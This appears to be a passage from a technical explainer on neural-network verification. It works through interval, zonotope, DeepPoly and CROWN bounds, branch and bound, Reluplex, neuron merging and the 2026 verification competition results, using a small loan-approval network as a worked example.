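The rule replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a sloping band of height 2μ. The band is wide enough because the difference between ReLU(h) and λh is zero at h = 0 and rises in a straight line to 2μ at both ends of the range. The difference therefore always lies between 0 and 2μ, so some value of the new noise term βnew makes the equation true. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general recipe as a linear approximation plus an interval for its error. The recipe also works for curved activation functions, and DeepZ has versions for the sigmoid and tanh.

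In the loan example, l = −0.1 and u = 0.7, so λ = 0.875 and μ = 0.04375:

```
ReLU(h2) = 0.30625 + 0.175·β1 − 0.175·β2 + 0.04375·β3
m        = 0.59375 + 0.025·β1 + 0.375·β2 − 0.04375·β3
```

The coefficients in the last line add up to 0.44375, so m is at least 0.15, which proves the property. Most of the income term has cancelled, with its coefficient falling from 0.2 in h1 to 0.025 in m.

Zonotopes can give looser bounds than intervals. The band dips below zero, so the formula for ReLU(h2) allows values down to −0.0875, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The interval rule gives the correct lower bound, 0. A tool can run both methods and keep the tighter bound for each neuron.

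### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The third method stores inequalities. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, presented it as DeepPoly. Each neuron gets one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, written in terms of neurons in earlier layers, together with a numerical range. After an affine step, both bounds are simply the weighted sum itself. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses:

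```
ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l) / (u − l)
ReLU(h) ≥ h    if u > −l
ReLU(h) ≥ 0    otherwise
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Both lower bounds always hold, and keeping both would be more precise. DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of inequalities could otherwise multiply from layer to layer. It picks the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines.

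To bound the margin, DeepPoly starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. This is back-substitution. For a lower bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient is replaced by its lower bound and a neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper bound. In the loan example, h1 is always positive, so ReLU(h1) = h1, and the upper line for h2 is 0.875·h2 + 0.0875:

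```
m = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2)
  ≥ h1 − 0.875·h2 − 0.0875
  = (x1 + x2) − 0.875·(x1 − x2) − 0.0875
  = 0.125·x1 + 1.875·x2 − 0.0875
  ≥ 0.125·0.4 + 1.875·0.1 − 0.0875
  = 0.15
```

Only the last step uses the ranges of income and savings, after the two income terms have nearly cancelled. The interval method inserts ranges at every layer, so the income terms cannot cancel.

DeepZ and DeepPoly give the same lower bound on the margin because DeepZ's band has the same upper edge as DeepPoly's region. DeepPoly's upper bound is tighter. It can use ReLU(h2) ≥ h2, which gives m ≤ 2·x2, or at most 1.0, the exact maximum. The edges of DeepZ's band have to be parallel, so its upper bound is 1.0375. For any single unstable ReLU, DeepPoly's region is never larger in area than DeepZ's band, though this doesn't guarantee a better final bound in every network.

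The DeepPoly paper has an example with two hidden layers that shows the same effects. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and a neuron in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Intervals give an upper bound of 4 for this neuron and back-substitution gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. At the output, the two scores have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't show which score is higher. But the first score equals the second plus 1 plus a quantity that is never negative, so subtracting the scores before bounding them shows that the first is always higher by at least 1. Verifiers therefore bound the margin (the difference between the scores) instead of comparing the scores' ranges.

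CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, uses closely related linear bounds and the same backward pass. Any line α·h with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU, so a tool can search for the slopes that give the best final result. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid method, computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with intervals and uses back-substitution only for the output. On the loan network it also gives 0.15, because the interval ranges of h1 and h2 are already exact. In deeper networks the interval ranges become too wide, which loosens the ReLU bounds built on them.

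### How far each method can prove the loan decision

We can also find the largest ε at which each method still proves that the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) stays approved. For a general ε, h1 lies between 0.9 − 2ε and 0.9 + 2ε, and h2 between 0.3 − 2ε and 0.3 + 2ε.

Intervals subtract the highest h2 from the lowest h1, which gives 0.6 − 4ε. This is positive only while ε is below 0.15.

Up to ε = 0.15, h2 is never negative, so the linear bounds are exact. Above that, the lowest bound occurs at the corner where income is 0.6 − ε and savings are 0.3 − ε, which gives h1 = 0.9 − 2ε and h2 = 0.3. The range of h2 is 4ε wide, so the upper line has slope (0.3 + 2ε)/(4ε). The corner is 2ε from the lower end of the range, so the line's value there is 0.15 + ε. Subtracting this from h1 gives 0.75 − 3ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.25.

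| Method | Lower bound on m | At ε = 0.2 | Proves approval for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 − 4ε | −0.2 | ε below 0.15 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) or linear bounds, from ε = 0.15 | 0.75 − 3ε | 0.15 | ε below 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.6 − 2ε | 0.2 | ε below 0.30 |

At the worst corner, the true value of ReLU(h2) is 0.3, but the upper line gives 0.15 + ε. The difference, ε − 0.15, is the only error the linear bounds introduce here, and it equals 0.05 at ε = 0.2. Treating negative and non-negative h2 as separate cases removes this error and reaches 0.30.

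Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a property over a large region. For the savings property in the first section (s = 0, savings of at least 0.1, any income), they improve the lower bound from the −0.8 given by intervals to about −0.33, which is still too low to prove the property. Because h2 ranges over [−1, 0.9] in this set, the upper line is 0.47 too high at h2 = 0, compared with 0.09 in the region around (0.6, 0.3).

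### What the first tools proved

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues measured how much the choice of shape affects what AI2 can prove about real networks. They used the brightening properties described in the first section, in which a limit δ sets which pixels count as bright and how far they can change. On the largest fully connected network for handwritten digits, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of 60 properties with intervals, none of them with a δ above 0.005. With zonotopes it proved 43. On a convolutional network for digits, it proved no properties with intervals once δ reached 0.025, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045.

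Zonotopes had a smaller advantage on colour photographs. For the network of the same shape trained on these photographs, intervals proved 25 of 60 properties and zonotopes proved 35. For the convolutional network trained on photographs, the two methods proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ.

AI2 could also keep several zonotopes at once, so it didn't have to join the two halves after every ReLU. Allowing up to 64 of them raised the count on the large digit network from 43 to 45. On a smaller six-layer network, this version proved 57 of 60 properties, while the exact solver Reluplex proved 3 within its limit of an hour per property.

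General polyhedra, which allow any set of linear inequalities, are more precise than zonotopes. But analysis with polyhedra took several days on even the smallest networks, whereas zonotopes needed less than ten seconds on average for the fully connected digit networks. DeepPoly allows only two inequalities per neuron, to keep some of the precision of polyhedra without the long running time.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences against attacks. For 20 random digit images, they took the direction in which a standard attack changes the pixels and measured how far along it AI2 could prove that the label stays the same. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network. Two defences raised it only to 0.031 and 0.042. A third, which trains on images altered by a stronger, multi-step attack, raised it to 0.209. These proofs cover only one line through each image, not a ball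 around it, so they don't rule out other attacks.

DeepZ's main result used the more common L∞ ball. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 97% of the cases tried on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average.

DeepPoly extended the method to rotated images. Rotating an image changes many pixels together, and one box around all the rotated versions is too large to prove anything. The DeepPoly paper therefore divides the range of angles into small pieces, proves the property for each piece and combines the results. It reports the first proofs of robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels, as image software normally does.

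### Networks with millions of neurons

Much of the later progress came from faster implementations of the same rules. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Scepter. During back-substitution, most coefficients are zero and many others repeat, because a convolution uses the same few weights everywhere. Other tools work out this pattern again in every analysis. The pattern depends mostly on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input region, so Scepter works it out once and generates a program for that architecture. The program runs faster and, in exact arithmetic, computes the same bounds.

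Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on two image networks, ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison finished on either network, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that goes beyond these methods, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

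Scepter's measurements also give a fair comparison of what the methods cost, since they all ran in the same system on the same graphics processor. The times are per image, and each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers of 200 | 1,610 | 0.03 ms | 0.05 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.46 ms | 0.74 ms | 17 ms | 12 ms |
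| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 21 s | 8 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | not completed | 45 s |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | not completed | 909 s |

On small networks the differences in running time hardly matter, so there is little reason to settle for intervals. On VGG-16, DeepPoly takes almost 400 times as long as intervals. Zonotopes are faster than DeepPoly on the smallest network in the table, but they lose this advantage on larger networks because every unstable ReLU adds a noise term that later layers must also process. The hybrid is nearly as fast as intervals at every network size, so it is a sensible first attempt on a large network.

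Hardware and software have improved greatly since DeepZ appeared. Scepter runs the DeepZ analysis in 0.07 seconds per image on a digit network with 88,544 neurons, almost exactly the size of the one in DeepZ's headline result, and with a slightly larger ε of 0.14.

An analysis can finish computing its bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove anything. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write that Scepter certifies both ResNet50 and VGG-16, but their headline results for the two networks are about speed and size, not certified accuracy. The regions were also tiny, with an ε of 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16, on a scale where one brightness level is about 0.004. A ball that small around a digital photograph with 256 brightness levels contains no other such photograph. A proof for it can cover slight numerical differences in how software prepares the image, but no change that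 an attacker could save in a normal image file. The verification contest uses ε values 50 to 800 times larger.

The benefit of the speed is clearer on small networks. One set of contest problems contains 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. A procedure that repeatedly divides the input region and bounds each piece solved all 80 in under 19 seconds each when it used Scepter. With an older tool, auto_LiRPA, it solved 12 in 25 seconds.

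### Language models

Language models are harder to bound than image classifiers. They are transformers, and a transformer's attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Neither an affine rule nor a ReLU rule covers this. Suppose one value is 1 + 0.1·β1 and the other is 1 + 0.1·β2. Their product is:

```
1 + 0.1·β1 + 0.1·β2 + 0.01·β1·β2
```

The last term isn't linear, so a zonotope has to replace it with a new noise term, 0.01·β3. An attention layer contains many such products, followed by exponentials and divisions that also need to be approximated.

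*NLP Verification* (2024) divides earlier work on language into three groups, based on intervals, zonotopes and randomised smoothing, a statistical method, and notes that zonotopes give tighter bounds than intervals. Much of this work concerned small classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two transformer layers and 4.4 million parameters, on texts of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). It also applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a text generator with 124 million parameters, to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when the model's numerical input changes slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens, and computing the derivatives of all the scores would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them. The tests used 50 inputs for each size of input change (ε).

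*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies zonotopes to models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is still very small next to the models behind current chatbots. As in the contest's problems on chatbot sentences, the regions also contain points that encode no text. A proof that the next token is stable in such a region doesn't show that the model would answer a reworded question the same way.

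### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

DeepZ and DeepPoly both relax each unstable ReLU separately, replacing its graph with a simple region in the plane of its input and output. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and h and above by DeepPoly's upper line. A verifier could keep the whole triangle for every unstable ReLU and use linear programming to find the lowest margin consistent with all of them. No convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can give a tighter bound from the same ranges. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

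DeepPoly already reaches this limit on the loan network. The lower bound on m depends only on the upper edge of the triangle for h2, and DeepPoly uses that edge. No such method can therefore improve on the bound of 0.15 at ε = 0.2 or the radius of 0.25, whatever lower slopes it chooses.

An inequality that involves both neurons can do better. At ε = 0.2, the following holds throughout the region:

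```
ReLU(h2) ≤ 0.875·h2 + 0.125·h1 − 0.025
```

It is enough to check the four corners of the region, because the left side is a convex function of income and savings and the right side is linear. At the corners (0.4, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), the left side is 0.3, 0.7, 0 and 0.3, and the right side is 0.3, 0.7, 0 and 0.4. Using this inequality in the back-substitution gives:

```
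m ≥ h1 − 0.875·h2 − 0.125·h1 + 0.025
  = 0.875·(h1 − h2) + 0.025
  = 1.75·x2 + 0.025
  ≥ 0.2
```

This is the true minimum. The single-neuron line added a constant 0.0875 to 0.875·h2. The joint inequality adds an amount that depends on h1, and at the worst corner, where h1 is 0.5, it adds only 0.0375. The difference of 0.05 is exactly how far the linear bounds had fallen short of the true minimum. The same construction works for every ε up to 0.30.

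Finding good joint inequalities takes a lot of computation in a large network. Tools such as PRIMA compute them for groups of neurons throughout the network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, argue that this may not scale and propose computing them for only a few neurons. Their method considers 4 joint inequalities of each type for a group of two neurons, 20 for a group of three and 72 for a group of four, so they limit groups to three neurons. They choose the neurons by estimating where the single-neuron bounds are loosest, using a score adapted from methods that decide which ReLU to split into cases.

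Shmuel and Katz tested this in the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness problems for small digit classifiers, with a time limit of almost four hours per problem. Marabou with DeepPoly solved 202 of them, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. With joint inequalities for a few selected neurons, it solved 301, and the average time per solved problem fell from 751 to 619 seconds. With joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because most runs timed out. The selective method applied its inequalities only at the start and used DeepPoly for all later bounding, because repeating the joint step would have taken too much computation.

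The gains depended heavily on the network. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the selective method solved 98 of 100 problems, while DeepPoly solved 33. On another with five such layers, DeepPoly already solved 97, leaving little room for improvement. On a network that included multiplications and a softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, jointly relaxing nearly everything solved all 36 problems. The selective method solved 29 but took an average of 54 seconds, compared with 6,485 for the full method.

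## What to do when the bounds decide nothing or the network is too large

The loan network approves the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0 for every ε below 0.30, but linear bounds prove this only for ε below 0.25. At ε = 0.27, income lies in [0.33, 0.87] and savings in [0.03, 0.57], which puts h2 in [−0.24, 0.84]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.75 − 3 · 0.27 = −0.06, so the verifier returns "unknown", although the true minimum margin is 0.06.

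When the bounds decide nothing, most tools search for a counterexample. If they find none, they split the problem into cases and bound each one. Another option is to replace the network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse.

### Searching for a counterexample

The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts from an input in the region, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moves the input back if it has left the region, and repeats many times. The search takes little compute and finds most of the counterexamples that better tools find, so most of the extra work in a sophisticated verifier goes into proofs. At the 2026 verification contest, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple ran this search and then tried linear bounds, without splitting anything. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as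 the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

A failed search gives no hint about where the bounds are too loose. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take a candidate from the linear bound itself, namely the input at which the bound is lowest. For the loan network at ε = 0.27, back-substitution gives:

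```
m ≥ 0.222·x1 + 1.778·x2 − 0.187
```

Both coefficients are positive, so the lowest point is at the lowest income and savings, (0.33, 0.03). Running the network there gives h1 = 0.36, h2 = 0.30 and m = 0.06, an approval. The bounds allow a violation of the property at this point, but the real network doesn't violate it, so the point is a spurious counterexample. With s = 1, the same calculation gives the same income and savings, but the network now computes m = 0.36 − 0.50 = −0.14. This is a real counterexample, so the verifier can stop.

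### Splitting into cases

At the spurious counterexample, the upper line for ReLU(h2) is 0.12 too high, which accounts for the whole difference between −0.06 and 0.06. Splitting on the sign of h2 removes this error:

```
case h2 ≥ 0:   m = h1 − h2 = 2·x2   ≥ 2·0.03       = 0.06
case h2 < 0:   m = h1 = x1 + x2     ≥ 0.33 + 0.03  = 0.36
```

Every applicant in the region belongs to one of the two cases, and both lower bounds are positive, so the property is proved. The same split proves the savings property from the first section (s = 0, savings of at least 0.1, any income). The lower bounds for its two cases are 0.2 and 0.1, whereas linear bounds without the split gave only −0.33.

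In a larger network, one split is rarely enough. Branch and bound repeats the procedure until no undecided case is left:

```
put the whole problem in a queue
while the queue is not empty:
    take a case and compute a lower bound on m
    if the bound is positive, the case is proved
    otherwise run the network where the bound is lowest
        if m ≤ 0 there, stop: counterexample
        if not, split the case in two and queue both halves
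stop: property proved
```

Splitting on unstable ReLUs is a complete method for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each remaining case and the exact minimum is easy to compute. But n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured the effect of splitting ReLUs in α,β-CROWN on five networks for digits and small photographs. The search trees had between 163 and 2,535 cases, depending on the network. On each network, the bound stayed the same or improved in at least 96.6% of steps. It can get worse because the tool searches for new ReLU slopes after each split and may settle on poorer ones. Since the bounds rarely get worse, Ren and colleagues split several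 ReLUs at once and go back if they have split more than necessary. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

The order of the splits matters too. A widely used rule estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A refinement, filtered smart branching, computes the bounds for a few promising candidates before choosing. Li and colleagues object that such rules judge a neuron by its effect over the whole region, when the proof may be failing at one particular point. In their example, two neurons have equal weight in the output, but one has the range [−2, 18] and the other [−4, 4], so the first looks more uncertain. At the spurious counterexample, their values are 8 and 0. The upper line there is 1.0 too high for the wide neuron and 2.0 for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow neuron removes twice as much error.

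### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gets exact answers in a different way. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Each ReLU neuron becomes a pair of variables, one for its value before the activation function and one for after. As the solver adjusts the variables, it keeps all the linear equations true but can let a pair break the ReLU rule and repair it later.

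Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network with one input x, two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds the two. The solver must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too low, and the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep the output equation true, it sets the first neuron's "after" value to 0.5. The neuron's "before" value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises that to 0.5 as well. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second neuron's "before" value to be −0.5, which agrees with its "after" value of 0. Every condition now holds, so the solver has found an answer without splitting any ReLU.

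Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing the same input-output pair five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable, which often rules out one of a ReLU's cases. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

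Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple, satisfiable properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds. Z3 and CVC4, two well-known solvers for logical formulas, solved none in four hours, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three.

Harder properties still took Reluplex a long time. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the property that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. At the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including these, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

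In 2019, Guy Katz and colleagues released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It keeps the combination of a linear solver and case splitting but adds more powerful bounding methods, such as the DeepPoly bounds and joint inequalities that Shmuel and Katz compared. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, learns from contradictions by recording impossible combinations of splits so that the search doesn't try them again.

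### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set leads to an output in a given set, for example a refusal. If such an input exists, anyone who is given it can confirm the answer quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always found the answer quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

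One of those problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can all be true at once. The proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. One suitable network is:

```
for the clause (a or not b or c):   r = ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))
for each variable a:                q = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

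y1 = 1 − (sum of all r)
y2 = sum of all q
```

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, r is 0 when its clause is true and 1 when the clause is false. The value q is the smaller of a and 1 − a, so it is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. The clauses can therefore all be true together exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. This means a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier to verify. Even among networks built from 3-SAT, four tools solved all 100 in the contest, which had up to 100 variables each.

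### Fast bounds for each case

Branch and bound may have to compute bounds for thousands of cases. Linear programming can treat "h2 < 0" as one more constraint, but the solvers are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN's linear bounds are fast to compute, but in their basic form they don't fully use the constraint that a split adds. In the loan example, the bound of 0.36 for the case h2 < 0 comes from the point (0.33, 0.03), which is outside that case because h2 is 0.30 there.

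Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the split without a linear-programming solver. If h2 is negative and β is any number that is at least zero, then β·h2 is never positive. Adding it to the margin can only lower it, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

```
m = h1  ≥  h1 + β·h2
        =  (1 + β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2

β = 0:     x1 + x2  ≥  0.36
β = 1:     2·x1     ≥  0.66
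```

With β = 1, the bound is as high as it can be, because applicants in this case have savings above their income, and income is at least 0.33. For a case with h2 ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·h2 instead. In a deep network, every split neuron gets its own β, and the verifier includes the extra terms layer by layer during back-substitution. It then jointly improves the β values and the slopes α of the lower ReLU lines by small gradient steps. Every permitted choice of α and β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time.

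For fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best values of α and β give the same bound that linear programming would find. Wang and colleagues' method can find a tighter bound because it also narrows those ranges as it runs.

The β terms also help a verifier detect empty cases. A combination of splits often describes no input, and a verifier that can't detect this will keep splitting it. In the loan example, h1 is at least 0.36, so nobody has h1 < 0. If a verifier considered this case anyway, its bound would be at least −0.84 + 0.36·β, which grows without limit as β increases. Branch and bound with plain CROWN bounds isn't complete, because it can't detect such cases. Wang and colleagues proved that their version with β terms is complete.

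The new method was compared with earlier ones on three networks for small colour photographs, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. On one network, an older branch-and-bound method based on linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the properties, while the new method took 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. The new method computed each bound so quickly that it could examine about 208,000 cases per property, compared with about 1,000 for the older method. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since the older method ran on ordinary processors.

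Stopping branch and bound early still gives useful results. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, linear bounds alone proved 15.8% of 1,000 test images robust, PRIMA's joint inequalities proved 59.8%, and branch and bound proved 72.7%. Attacks had shown that at most 73.2% could be robust, so branch and bound left only five images undecided.

These bounds became the core of α,β-CROWN. Its developers have since added inequalities that involve multiple neurons and, for small networks, an exact method that uses a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. In 2025 they added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that are already proved. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers report that this more than halved both problem size and running time on some control problems.

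### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input region. At ε = 0.27, it could divide the applicants at savings of 0.3. In the lower half, h2 is never negative, so the linear bound is exact and gives 0.06. In the upper half, the bound is 0.44, which completes the proof. Splitting income at 0.6 is less effective. The upper half again gives 0.06, but the lower half gives −0.02 and needs another split.

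Input splitting works well if the network has few inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, which has five. Each split narrows the ranges of many neurons and can make several ReLUs stable. Input splitting also works for networks with curved activation functions, which don't become linear when a verifier splits a neuron at zero.

Splitting the input ranges is usually impractical for images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of one barely changes the bounds. Halving all of them would produce 2^3072 boxes. The work required for neuron splitting depends instead on the number of unstable ReLUs, and most ReLUs in a robustly trained network are stable if ε is small. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, another zonotope-based tool, splits both at the same time.

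### Replacing the network with a smaller one

The methods described so far keep the network as it is and approximate the values of its neurons. Another kind of abstraction merges neurons to make a smaller network whose output is always at least as bad as the original's, so a proof for the small network also holds for the large one.

Suppose the bank uses a slightly larger network with three hidden neurons:

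```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 − x2 + 0.2s
h3 = x1 − 3·x2
m  = ReLU(h1) − 0.5·ReLU(h2) − 0.5·ReLU(h3)
```

Both h2 and h3 count towards refusal, so they can be merged. The merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights for each input, which gives 1 for income, −1 for savings and 0.2 for s. Its output weight is the sum of theirs, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The result is the original loan network. Since incomes, savings and s are never negative, the merged neuron's value is never lower than that of h2 or h3, so the smaller network's margin is never higher than the larger one's. The proof at ε = 0.27 therefore also holds for the larger network.

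However, some counterexamples are spurious. With income 0.6, savings 0.05 and s = 1, the small network gives a margin of −0.1 and refuses. For the same input, the larger network has h1 = 0.65, h2 = 0.75 and h3 = 0.45, so its margin is 0.05 and it approves. The verifier then has to separate h2 and h3 again and repeat the analysis.

Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz developed this method in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). The general loop of simplifying, checking a counterexample and refining is older. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes it as part of model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

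In a deep network, raising one neuron may increase the output along one path and decrease it along another, so it isn't clear which weights a merged neuron can safely use. The method therefore first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the copies differ in whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and in whether raising them raises or lowers the final output. These two properties define a neuron's type, and only neurons of the same type can be merged. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) states that the merged neuron takes the larger or the smaller of the incoming weights, depending on its type, and the sum of the outgoing weights. The paper contributes a way to reuse information from verifying one merged network when verifying the next.

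In 2019, Pavithra Prabhakar and Zahra Rahimi Afzal proposed a version that needs no such types. It merges neurons into one whose weights are intervals. In the example, the weight for savings becomes [−3, −1] and the weight for s becomes [0, 0.2]. For the applicant above, the merged neuron then lies in [0.45, 0.75] and the margin in [−0.1, 0.2], which includes the true value of 0.05. In 2020, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur generalised this to other activation functions and to shapes other than intervals, including ones that record how several weights are related. Their theory of "abstract neural networks" also gives the conditions an activation function must meet for the merging to be sound.

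Other methods differ mainly in which neurons they remove. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset. This keeps the network's behaviour close to the original, but the merged neurons may behave differently on other inputs, so a proof also needs a bound on the error from merging. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) can merge or delete neurons. It estimates how much accuracy each step would lose, and when a counterexample is spurious, it first restores the neurons that recover the most accuracy on that counterexample.

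Merging neurons can save a lot of time when a small network is enough for the proof. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, Elboher and colleagues' method let Marabou solve more properties within the time limit than it did alone. But Marabou did not take part in the 2026 contest, and none of the descriptions of the 13 tools that did mentions merging neurons. This may be because the network can grow fourfold before it shrinks, the error from taking the largest or smallest weight accumulates from layer to layer, and every spurious counterexample means analysing a new network. Over the same years, computing bounds on graphics processors became so fast that the size of the network mattered less than the looseness of the bounds, which branch and bound directly reduces.

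*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses merging in a different setting, to produce proofs that another program can check. Its merging method, from CORA, combines neurons that have similar bounds for the set of inputs under analysis. If two neurons both stay between 0.40 and 0.42 for all of those inputs, treating them alike loses little precision.

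### The 2026 competition

The contest's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. A tool received 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set scored 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. These are the four leading tools and SuperSimple:

| Tool | Score | Solved | Share of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
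|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2021 and 2025. The surprise was Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak. They created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it finished ahead of verifiers that research groups had developed for years. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, optimised ReLU slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

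In the additional track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 problems and Vibecheck solved 232. That track included 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, and the tools found a counterexample to every one.

The percentages apply to these problems, not to neural networks in general. In the main track, 1,080 problems, almost a third of the total, came from a single set about classifying sentences, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Both leading tools solved all of these. Of the remaining problems, α,β-CROWN solved 91% and SuperSimple 32%.

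The designers of several other sets removed easy problems. For two sets of photographs, they left out images that plain CROWN bounds could prove, so SuperSimple proved none of the rest. For a set about small vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, they also removed images for which an attack could find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 problems, while the organisers credited ACT, which came tenth overall, with all 200. A false "proved" would be hard to notice here because the problems with known counterexamples were removed. The designers of another set, which has 120 problems, rewrote some of its networks to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing what the networks compute.

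The tools had an advantage because their developers could choose different settings for each set, whereas someone with a new network would have to find good settings alone. The organisers want to reduce such tuning in future.

The hardest problems still can't be solved within the contest's time limits. One set contains 60 robustness problems for networks trained to be provable. When the set was put together, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 18 of these problems in 1,000 seconds, and at the contest it solved 38 of the 60. On 45 problems for traffic-sign recognition networks whose weights are mostly limited to −1 and 1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

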